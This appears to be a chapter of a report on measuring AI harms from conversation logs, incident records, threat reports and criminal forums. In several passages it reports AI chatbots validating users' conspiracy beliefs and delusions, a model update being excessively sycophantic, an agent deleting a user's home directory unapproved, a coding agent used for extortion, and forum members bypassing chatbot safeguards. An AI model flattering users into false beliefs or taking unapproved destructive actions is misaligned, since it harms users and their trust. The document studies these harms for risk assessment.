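About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Severe potential for reality distortion was rarer, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe potential for value judgement distortion and for action distortion was rarer still, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Reality distortion drops from first to last among the three when moderate cases are included. The team clustered 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion. Anyone ranking harms in a risk case should therefore first state which level of severity they are using.

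The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those on health. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all traffic. A company whose users mainly want relationship advice would badly underestimate its own rate if it used Claude's overall rate.

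Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and most still believed the theories. In another 0.018 percent, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me".

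The team thinks these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would push the figures up, and the team had only a handful of real examples to check this part of the analysis against.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to the models. The share also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase.

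A change in who gives ratings could raise the disempowering share of rated conversations even if the number of disempowering ones stays the same. Suppose that users rate 50 disempowering conversations a month throughout the year, and that complaints about basic errors initially bring the monthly total of rated conversations to 1,000. If better models later reduce those complaints and the total falls to 500, the disempowering share doubles from 5 to 10 percent. A trend in rated conversations is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that a product is becoming more harmful.

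Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also did so when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but conversations with signs that the user regretted their actions were rated well below average. A developer that relies on complaints to find harm would therefore miss many people its chatbot has misled. Training a model to earn more approval could also make the problem worse.

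### When most of the flags are wrong

Classifier errors matter most when the harm is rare. Researchers describe these errors with sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag.

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent screens a million conversations, of which 0.1 percent are harmful, it will flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 15 percent of the 5,895 flags will be correct, and the flagged rate of 0.59 percent will be nearly six times the true rate.

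If researchers know both error rates, they can correct for them. The flagged rate consists of true cases caught and harmless cases flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 ÷ 0.895 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1 percent.

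The correction is accurate only if the figure for specificity is accurate. If researchers believed specificity was 99.6 percent, they would estimate a true rate of 0.21 percent, more than double the right answer. At 99.4 percent, their estimate would be below zero. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 19,000 harmless conversations.

Checking a random sample of the flags takes far less work. If people read 400 of the 5,895 flagged conversations and found that 15 percent were real cases, they could estimate the true rate at between 0.08 and 0.12 percent, assuming the 90 percent sensitivity was right. Clio's privacy protections prevent this check. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio gives employees no access to users' raw conversations.

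Sharma and colleagues report how often the model agreed with a person, but not its sensitivity and specificity for severe cases, so readers can't apply the formula to their 0.076 percent. The filter helps by removing most of the harmless traffic before the larger model rates the rest. But if that model wrongly rated 0.5 percent of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe, it would produce about 550 false alarms, nearly half of the 1,140 cases. Fifty labelled conversations are too few to rule this out, because a classifier that made no such mistake on 50 harmless conversations could still have an error rate of almost 6 percent. Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not precise estimates, and a risk case should treat the 0.076 percent as a rough indication of scale.

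Measuring rarer events requires an even more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating its election rules appeared in about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations, or about five. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9 percent would produce about 250 false alarms in that sample, so the low figure implies either a far more accurate classifier or further checks. With a count this small, the true rate could plausibly be a third as high or more than twice as high. The finding supports a claim that such requests are very rare on Claude, but a later rise from five to eight would be weak evidence of a real increase.

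### Measuring risk factors instead

Another approach is to count specific things that the chatbot writes instead of looking for harm. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm. In four of them, the AI claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the others, it encourages attachment, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to always agree with the user, or helps violate someone's privacy.

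The Microsoft researchers generated 47,062 AI responses for training and testing. A simple classifier picked out likely cases, and a language model then judged those. On responses that a person had labelled, 86 percent of the system's flags were right, and it found 76 percent of the true cases. The system did worst on claims of emotion.

The 86 percent precision would not hold in ordinary use, because the team wrote prompts to provoke the eight behaviours and chose the labelled responses so that positive cases were well represented. If a third of the test responses were positive, but only 1 percent of ordinary responses are, then with the same error rates about 11 percent of flags would be correct in ordinary use. Anyone who reads a precision figure in a risk case should ask how common the behaviour was in the test data.

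Akpinar and colleagues warn that a single flag is not evidence of psychological harm. One affectionate reply may do no harm, but dozens over several weeks might, and the effect depends on circumstances that the log doesn't record. They therefore propose tracking how flags build up over time. In a set of conversations from research on delusions, they found that flags occurred together and in neighbouring replies far more often than they would by chance.

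This method doesn't require guessing what a user feels, and it measures something the developer can change. If an update doubles the rate at which a chatbot presents itself as better than human friends, the developer has good reason to act without waiting for proof of harm. But the flags can only help estimate how many people are exposed, so researchers need experiments or diary studies to estimate the chance of harm.

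### Who holds the records

Developers have the largest collections of conversations and can sample from all their consumer traffic, but outsiders usually can't see the data. Researchers without access can use conversations that people have agreed to make public, or recruit users who will share their chat histories.

WildChat, the best-known public collection, offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations. It required no account and ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so its users were probably more technical than most, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). Public logs can also reveal uses that a company prefers not to discuss. The same paper notes that recent company reports on chatbot use do not mention erotic content.

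Records of real conversations also have gaps. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the open version of the newest WildChat collection has 3.2 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million that were toxic. The removed conversations were almost a third of the original and would be the most useful for studying harm. The remainder is highly repetitive. When the researchers removed frequently repeated queries, about 1 million English conversations shrank to 248,000. Counting the raw conversations would greatly exaggerate whatever a few persistent users or automated scripts were doing.

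Another collection, ShareChat, gathers conversations that users of several chatbots chose to share publicly. *ShareChat* (2025) criticises collections like WildChat for observer bias, since people who agree in advance to publication may write differently. Sharing afterwards avoids this, but people probably share funny or impressive chats and keep embarrassing ones private. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used both collections to study how often users question a chatbot's answers. The collections cover different models and obtained their chats in different ways, so a difference between them could have several causes.

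Researchers can also obtain conversation histories from users who are paid to share them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans, obtained through Measure Protocol, a company that pays people who opt in to sharing their data. The histories covered July to October 2025 and contained more than 1.1 million prompts. In about 84,600 conversations on health and finance, the researchers looked for moments when users repeated a request or asked what an answer meant. They treat these as signs that the user was struggling, but note that they did not measure mental effort directly.

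The researchers never saw names, but approved staff could read the text, and two of them labelled 4,000 conversations by hand to train a classifier. Clio's users can't do this. Full histories also let researchers follow one person for months, whereas Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation. However, the method introduces selection bias, because someone who has confided a crime or an affair to a chatbot is unlikely to sell the transcript.

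Larger panels also leave out people who would never join one. This is true even of the panel at Rutgers University, which has 73,852 people in the United States and 3.4 million analysed conversations, enough to study fairly rare events.

### What summaries and anonymised logs give away

Removing names from a log does not make it anonymous. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. More than a third of the messages contained personal information. The researchers removed every message they had flagged for stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to guess the users' demographics from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender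 and 0.51 for age group.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified half of the women as men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and it got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. These errors matter to risk assessors as well as to people who worry about privacy. An analyst who used a model like this to study whether older people are more vulnerable would have had no correctly identified older people in the data.

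Publishing only summaries is safer, but summaries can still leak private information. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted fake email addresses and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and automatically deleted anything that looked like an identifier, which stopped every leak. The test was easier to pass because the deletion rules included the patterns of the planted strings. The protection also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. A minimum cluster size removes the rarest behaviour first, which may be the most important behaviour in a study of harm.

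Clio's summaries do not quote conversations, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could still extract secrets from them. In the test, the attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and was almost always right when naming a disease. The researchers used artificial medical chats and their own copy of Clio, so they exposed no real users. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

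Anthropic had commissioned its own test, in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published summaries and failed. The company considers planted conversations a remote threat, because an attacker would not know when a study was collecting data and the conversations would have to survive random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's privacy then depends mainly on the attack being impractical, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance. The Imperial test is reassuring about strangers who only read the published data, but it did not cover attackers who can plant conversations in it.

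### What never reaches the log

People can download some models and run them on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no record. Someone planning a serious crime has an obvious reason to do this. Many businesses have also arranged for developers not to keep their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that will store these businesses' records on infrastructure they control while still checking for misuse. The company explains that thieves have used stolen business credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. Under this arrangement, a study that uses only the developer's records would still leave those customers out.

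Even a complete log may contain a resignation letter without showing whether the user sent it. People also move between services. If a company suspends a fraudster who then opens an account elsewhere, its logs will show less fraud while the number of victims stays the same. A lonely user who leaves for a companion app will look like someone who no longer needs a chatbot. Misuse cases that developers publish and discussions on criminal forums can supply a little of the missing information.

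Logs may not reliably show even ordinary work. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) reports on a working paper by Bick and colleagues that compared chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft with surveys of workers. The correlation between the two sources on which tasks people use AI for was as low as 0.10, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The logs showed no use for directly running an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43 percent of workers. Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers sorted chats into tasks, and surveys also contain errors. Even so, a developer that sees no managers in its logs should not conclude that managers are unaffected.

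The other difficulty is that developers mostly study themselves. They choose the questions, and their own models grade the conversations. According to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel objects that there is "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Self-study can produce unflattering findings, such as those Sharma and colleagues published about Anthropic, but readers can't know which studies a company decided not to run or publish.

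### Letting outsiders in

The demand for outside access dates back to at least 2024, when *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* argued that governments and the public know very little about how people use AI. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, pools seven existing datasets so that it doesn't need access from the companies. Guo reports that it has 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users and 52 models. Researchers can use it to compare products in ways they can't with any company's report. But at the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a collection of that size would contain only about 19 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion.

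Developers have good reasons to be cautious about sharing conversations. These contain secrets that users never meant to share, and detailed accounts of misuse can teach others how to copy it. Companies also want to protect confidential information, which is a weaker reason for keeping the public uninformed about harm. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that sharing data safely was slow and took a lot of staff time.

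That report describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used Clio to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams chose their own questions and were free to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. The Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved handing over consequential tasks, meaning those that affect other people or are hard to undo.

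The outside researchers never saw the Claude conversations and depended on Anthropic to run the analysis. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected a badly worded question had distorted them. Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying chats.

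Anthropic also removed or edited some results before sharing them, including clusters that covered 4.28 percent of Stanford's conversations. The company says it redacted misuse only where the summary described how users had got around its safeguards. The Stanford paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), describes the removed material more broadly, as conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies. The gap hardly matters for a study of how people collaborate with AI, but it could contain most cases of a harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, because the missing conversations would outnumber the harmful ones by more than forty to one.

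Anthropic wants to expand the programme and is looking for ways to let outside teams refine their questions before the main analysis. It could also ask a random sample of users to let independent researchers read their chats. Even a few hundred flagged conversations would give a first, though probably biased, estimate of how many flags are correct.

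## Reading incident records and threat reports

Conversation logs usually end before any harm occurs, while incident records start with a person or company that has already been harmed and some belief about the part AI played. Each case has to get through several steps before publication.

### How a case gets into a record

Suppose a retired teacher sends $5,000 to the widowed engineer she met on a dating site, and a chatbot wrote his messages. She may go on believing in him for months. Once she realises that he never existed, she has to suspect that AI was involved, and fluent messages give her little reason to. Then she has to tell someone, which many victims of romance fraud are too ashamed to do. Finally, a police force, journalist or database editor has to decide that her case belongs in the record. As a formula:

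published cases = cases of harm × share noticed × share attributed to AI × share reported × share published

Each share applies to the cases left after the previous step. If there are 10,000 cases a year, victims might notice half of them, attribute 20 percent of those to AI, and report 10 percent of those. If the publisher accepts half of the reports, 50 cases appear in the record.

If news coverage teaches people to suspect AI and the attributed share rises to 40 percent, the record doubles to 100 cases with no more harm than before. Modest changes at several steps also multiply. If each of the four shares instead grows by half, the record grows from 50 cases to 253, while the true number is still 10,000. Harm can also rise without the record growing, because better-written messages may deceive more people and make victims slower to notice. The formula leaves out false attributions, in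 which a victim blames AI for a fraud that somebody carried out by hand.

Publishers also have very different rules for collecting cases. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of the best-known databases. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses language models to collect cases from international news and has more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and has just over 1,600. Neither number is an estimate of how many incidents have occurred.

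### Official warnings and counts

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally meant for security testing that lets AI agents look for and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC named six such frameworks and said their activity is "noisy" and therefore easy to detect. Its attribution of the attacks to AI is fairly solid because it rests on identifiable tools and not only on the attacks' speed.

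A risk case needs the change in total attacks, but the "marked rise" is unquantified and may not mean that the total had increased. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record rate of software patches. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Victims may have needed weeks to discover and report the attacks. But attackers may also have used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out by hand, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than the total.

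The NCSC's evidence also depends on attackers being easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future frameworks may be stealthier. If they are, the number of recorded attacks could fall while the actual number rises.

In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (roughly, "recent trends in personal data leaks through unauthorised access"), Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission counted the breach reports it received from companies in 2026, but its evidence that attackers used AI is less direct.

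| Month | Reports | Affecting more than 1 million people | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 | 197 |

The daily average rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. The commission had received 1,256 reports in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

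Some of the October jump could come from companies looking harder for break-ins. The table groups reports by the month they arrived, so it includes earlier break-ins that companies discovered late. On 9 October, the government asked businesses to check their access logs (Hayashi, 2026, *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起*). A company that checked and found an August break-in then had three to five days to report it.

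One attack can also produce many reports, because a contractor and its clients may each file one. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on an online service on 13 November that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If all of them reported it to the commission, that attack alone would add more reports than the 2,094 in the table. The same article cites a private survey that found only 237 breach cases in all of November, so the survey can't have counted every affected company separately. Anyone comparing the two sources would need to know what counts as a case in each.

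The largest breaches are better evidence that attacks really increased. In the first 16 days of October, the commission received 22 reports of breaches affecting more than a million people, compared with 19 in the previous six months combined. A company is less likely to overlook a breach of that size, although some of the 22 reports may concern the same attack. Reports had also been climbing since June, well before the government's October appeal. But the figures are preliminary and leave out reports that banks and telecoms companies file through other authorities.

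The commission's table has no column for AI. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026), Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said on 26 October that attackers were very likely using AI to survey targets and break in. The office described attackers who searched public web systems exhaustively and took personal data within a fairly short time. An expert quoted in ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026) said that outsiders cannot establish AI use in any single incident, but that it would be stranger to assume there was none. That inference is reasonable given the pattern of attacks, but it does not show that all 830 reported breaches involved AI.

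Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about AI-enabled fraud are weaker evidence of AI use than either of these, because victims submit them online and report what they believe happened. People can rarely distinguish a good voice clone from a practised impersonator over the phone. They are more likely to recognise crude fakes, and they will suspect AI more often after seeing it on the news. Unless investigators later find the fraudster's tools, the AI use is only alleged. Reported losses can also overstate the harm due to AI. If a victim lost $5,000 to a fraudster who used a chatbot, the harm due to AI is only the part that the same fraudster would not have obtained with a script.

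### What developers disclose about misuse

Developers can establish that a criminal used AI much more easily than victims can, because developers can read the conversations. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it described a state-sponsored group that had used the agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Such a report typically explains who the company thinks the attackers were, what they wanted, roughly which parts of the work the model did, and how the company responded, usually by closing accounts and alerting victims.

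Even with access to the conversations, a developer may not know how much the model helped. The extortionist might have managed a few of the 17 break-ins without it, or all of them more slowly. Similarly, the NCSC said that the weaknesses exploited in the autumn attacks were not new and that the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker, but that the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. In the four-factor model of misuse, these advantages mainly suggest more attempts per actor.

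These reports also omit most of the information needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. To turn that count into a rate, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the company had examined, how it chose them, how many other networks it had found but not described, and how many it had probably missed.

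A developer might publish 10 cases one year and 20 the next. If its investigators reviewed 1,000 suspicious accounts in the first year and 4,000 in the second, the share that led to a published case fell from 1 to 0.5 percent, even though the number of cases doubled. That share still isn't the rate of misuse among all users, because the investigators reviewed only suspicious accounts. Anthropic's 2026 figure for election misuse, about five conversations in 250,000, is more useful for estimating frequency because it includes a total.

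The risk of helping imitators or warning suspects justifies withholding some details, but not totals. A developer would give imitators and suspects little help by publishing the number of accounts it reviewed, the number it closed for each kind of misuse, and the dates on which it changed its detection methods.

Even with better totals, a developer's threat report would cover only that company's products. It may look reassuring only because criminals have switched to a cheap open model. The NCSC linked the low cost of the autumn attacks partly to such models.

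### Accounts from users and families

Some harms involve no criminal for a developer to catch and no breach that the law requires anyone to report. The Human Line Project, a support group, put a form on its website for people whose mental health had suffered in connection with a chatbot, and for their families and friends. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses submitted from August 2025 to February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 185 of the original 237, of which 95 came from users and 90 from people who knew them. Pairs of clinicians then coded each account.

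The clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. A third of all accounts described a relationship breaking down, 17 percent described someone losing a job, and four accounts described a suicide. Assessors need such details to estimate severity in a risk case.

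The numbers are less reliable than they look. Before a third clinician settled disagreements, the pairs had agreed on only 71 percent of accounts when judging whether delusions were present. Their kappa score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Morrin and colleagues suggest that brief accounts written after the event often don't show how firmly someone held a belief.

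The accounts also differed depending on who filled in the form. Loss of insight, meaning that people no longer recognised that something was wrong with their thinking, appeared 38 percentage points more often in accounts by family and friends than in users' own accounts. People in the middle of a delusion are badly placed to report one, but families may also come forward mainly in the worst cases. Previous psychiatric diagnoses appeared in 55 percent of users' own accounts but only 9 percent of those by family and friends, whose form had no question about them. The combined figure of 32 percent is therefore probably too low.

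Among the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, and that update could explain the pattern. Morrin and colleagues note that growing use of chatbots could also explain it. The timing of the form is another possible explanation, because it opened in August 2025 and people may have been most likely to report something recent.

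No total exists for these accounts either. Dividing the 126 accounts that featured ChatGPT by its roughly 900 million weekly users gives a risk of about one in seven million, but that figure is low mostly because few people had heard of the form. ChatGPT's 68 percent share of the accounts doesn't show that it is more dangerous than its rivals, since it may just have more users. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as preliminary signals, not as evidence of how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

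### Estimating cases that nobody recorded

With a second register, researchers can try to estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose that a support group has recorded 200 cases of chatbot-related delusions in one country over a year, and that hospitals have recorded 150. Thirty people appear in both registers. The support group has therefore found 30 of the hospitals' 150 cases, or 20 percent. If it has also found 20 percent of all cases, its 200 cases imply a total of 1,000:

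estimated total = cases in register A × cases in register B ÷ cases in both = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The registers contain 320 different people between them, so about 680 would be in neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Because only 30 people are in both registers, chance alone makes any total from about 700 to 1,300 plausible.

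The larger danger is that the registers may not be independent. The calculation assumes that being in one register doesn't change a person's chance of being in the other. If the true total is 2,000, two independent registers of these sizes would share about 15 people. But if hospital staff referred patients to the support group, the overlap could easily reach 30, and the estimate would fall to 1,000, half the true total. Severe cases also lower the estimate, even without referrals, because they are more likely to come to the attention of both the hospital and the support group.

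The estimate can also be too high. If the true total is 500, independent registers would share about 60 people. But families who have already told a hospital may see no point in filling in another form. If this halves the overlap to 30, the estimate is again 1,000, now twice the true total. The same three numbers are therefore compatible with either 500 or 2,000 cases.

Matching people between registers is also hard. The Human Line Project removed all identifying details before it passed on its accounts, which protects the people in them but prevents researchers from looking for them in hospital records. If researchers missed ten of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,500. A third register would help researchers test whether two of the registers depend on each other. But adding registers won't reveal people who have no chance of entering any of them, such as someone who lives alone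 and never doubts what the chatbot said.

### New harms and early signs of change

A single well-documented case can show that a harm is possible, however rare it is. Since Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used a coding agent to run an extortion campaign, a risk case can no longer assume that criminals wouldn't trust an agent with that work. Records can also reveal harms that nobody thought to include in a threat model, and a large, messy collection may be better for this than a small, carefully checked one.

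Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built a system to search Reddit for posts about harm from AI. A language model picked out 575,000 such posts from 5.7 million written in 1,000 of the site's forums between January 2025 and June 2026. The model then summarised each one, extracted short descriptions of the problems and merged these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without using any existing list of AI risks.

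The researchers then compared their Reddit categories with MIT's list of 24 kinds of risk, compiled from expert sources. The categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. People seldom post about harms to society as a whole, and more than 70 percent of the selected posts concerned harm to the writer. But the posts also described problems missing from MIT's list, such as opaque pay algorithms for delivery drivers and extra work for staff when managers adopt AI too early. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss or alteration of an AI companion.

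The number of posts is a poor measure of harm. In a check of 100 posts, about 30 percent of those the model had selected were not about AI harm. The most common category, at 45 percent, was user frustration, much of it over routine faults. The researchers counted fears as well as events, and one angry user can write many posts. Reddit's users are more often young, male, American and highly educated than the general public, so harms to older people or to those who don't speak English may hardly appear. Rowe and colleagues describe the system as a way to look for problems that deserve closer study.

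Incident records are most useful as an early warning. Posts about AI agents that took actions their users had not approved rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released agents that could operate a computer. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Greater use could account for much of this rise, but a developer does not need to know how often agents make such deletions before adding a confirmation step for deleting files.

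Posts about lost companions jumped within days of OpenAI launching GPT-5 and initially withdrawing GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI briefly restored the older model after users protested, and the posts jumped again when it retired the model for good in February 2026. A sudden change to a product gives thousands of people the same reason to complain in the same week. Gradual harms, such as a programmer's fading ability to debug, are unlikely to produce such a spike.

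## Studying offenders through their online forums

Incident records and threat reports begin when somebody notices an attack. Researchers can read offenders' own forums to track whether a criminal trade adopts AI, without having to recruit offenders as participants.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied offenders' forums using CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre database of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. Anyone can join the forums in their sample. Members discuss hacking, stolen accounts, cheating at video games, romance scams and ways to earn money with little effort, and some of their conversations have nothing to do with crime.

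### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

The team searched for threads (an opening post and its replies) that contained terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "AI". If one post matched, they kept the whole thread, because a reply often makes no sense without the question. This produced 808,526 threads. They then dropped every thread that started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. This cutoff relies on members opening a new thread for a new subject. The study would have missed a post about using ChatGPT for fraud in a long-running thread from 2021.

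The team then used a topic model, software that groups similar threads much as Clio groups similar conversations. It found 122 topics, and the team picked out 11 about AI to see how interest changed from month to month. Somebody still had to read the threads to learn what members were doing with AI.

The researchers picked 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across the model's topics. They then ran a language model on their own computers for four days to screen all 97,895 threads, and it flagged 2,603 that seemed to concern "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI) or the use of AI in hacking. Two researchers read the combined 3,203 threads, labelled what people were saying or doing in them, and grouped the labels into themes.

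One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the sites. The extra reading helps because a random sample of 300 threads can easily miss anything uncommon. If 100 of the 97,895 threads described a new kind of fraud, a random 300 would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one, while a random 20,000 would include about 20. At a minute each, the further discussions would have taken more than 330 hours to read. But only one person read them, so no second reader checked the judgements.

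Hughes and colleagues call this part of their work ethnographic, but the visit lasted only five hours and the researchers did not interview any members. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* described the results as an analysis of 100 million posts, which is the size of the database. The findings about how criminals use AI rest on the much smaller number of threads that people read.

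### Where the instruments failed

The team tested the topic model on six boards that one forum had set up for discussing AI. The model left 43.7 percent of their threads unsorted. It needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it would tend to miss a practice that only a few members had tried, as is often the case early in adoption.

The language model did worse. It had to give each thread one of five labels, including one for AI helping someone overcome a barrier and another for AI changing how someone worked. About 80 percent of the threads it picked out concerned AI or vibe coding, but the specific labels were almost always wrong. The team had found its results acceptable in an earlier trial on 100 threads, but fewer than five of those threads had received either of these two labels, so the trial could hardly have revealed the problem.

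This failure could easily have ended up in a risk case, because the model labelled 106 threads as examples of AI helping someone past a barrier, which is close to what an evaluator means by uplift. Hughes and colleagues discarded the labels and used the model only to find threads worth reading.

Even that use skewed the sample. The language model supplied 81 percent of the 3,203 threads, and those threads were longer and more detailed than the rest. On their own, they gave a "wholly misleading" picture because the model had been instructed to look for vibe coding. The random and topic-based samples included far more common uses of AI that were missing from the model's selection. Anyone judging a forum study should therefore ask how many threads the researchers chose at random, and be wary of percentages calculated from the rest.

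### What forum members did with AI

By the end of 2025, AI had caught on mainly in schemes that people had automated long before ChatGPT. These schemes earn very little per attempt, so they depend on volume. Forum members used chatbots to fill websites with text and collect advertising money, to run fake social media accounts, and to write e-books for sale. They still did a lot of editing by hand. Many complained that their income was falling, partly because people now ask a chatbot instead of clicking a search result.

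Some romance scammers used AI to hold more conversations at once, and others used it to make a few conversations more convincing. Forum members thought that the volume of automated messages had made targets suspicious, and that some potential victims had turned to AI companions instead. A few advised going back to real human contact and charging more for it. If they are right, AI in the four-factor model would raise the number of attempts per fraudster but lower the chance of success for every fraudster, including those who don't use AI. An uplift trial would miss this effect because its participants don't compete for the same victims.

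AI coding tools mostly saved time for members who could already program. Many of the success stories came from legitimate jobs and hobby projects. Beginners got little from the tools because they could not tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for next. They also needed the tools less than threat modelers might assume, because ready-made attack scripts already circulate cheaply or for free. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

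Many forum members were excited about chatbots sold specifically for crime, such as WormGPT, and asked for free access, but hardly any described using them for anything useful. People who claimed to have developed one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Members who tried to get round the safeguards of mainstream chatbots complained that their methods usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards discourage large-scale misuse by making it harder and more inconvenient, even though a determined person can get past them.

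The study also casts doubt on the idea that chatbots teach people to hack, because beginners go to forums for company and status as well as instruction. One member objected to AI posts, saying "I come here for human interaction" (the researchers altered the wording to protect the member). This is a useful corrective to lab tests that equate learning a crime with getting correct answers. However, people who join a forum are likely to be those who value company. Someone who learned alone from a chatbot would have little reason to post, and so would not have been included in the study.

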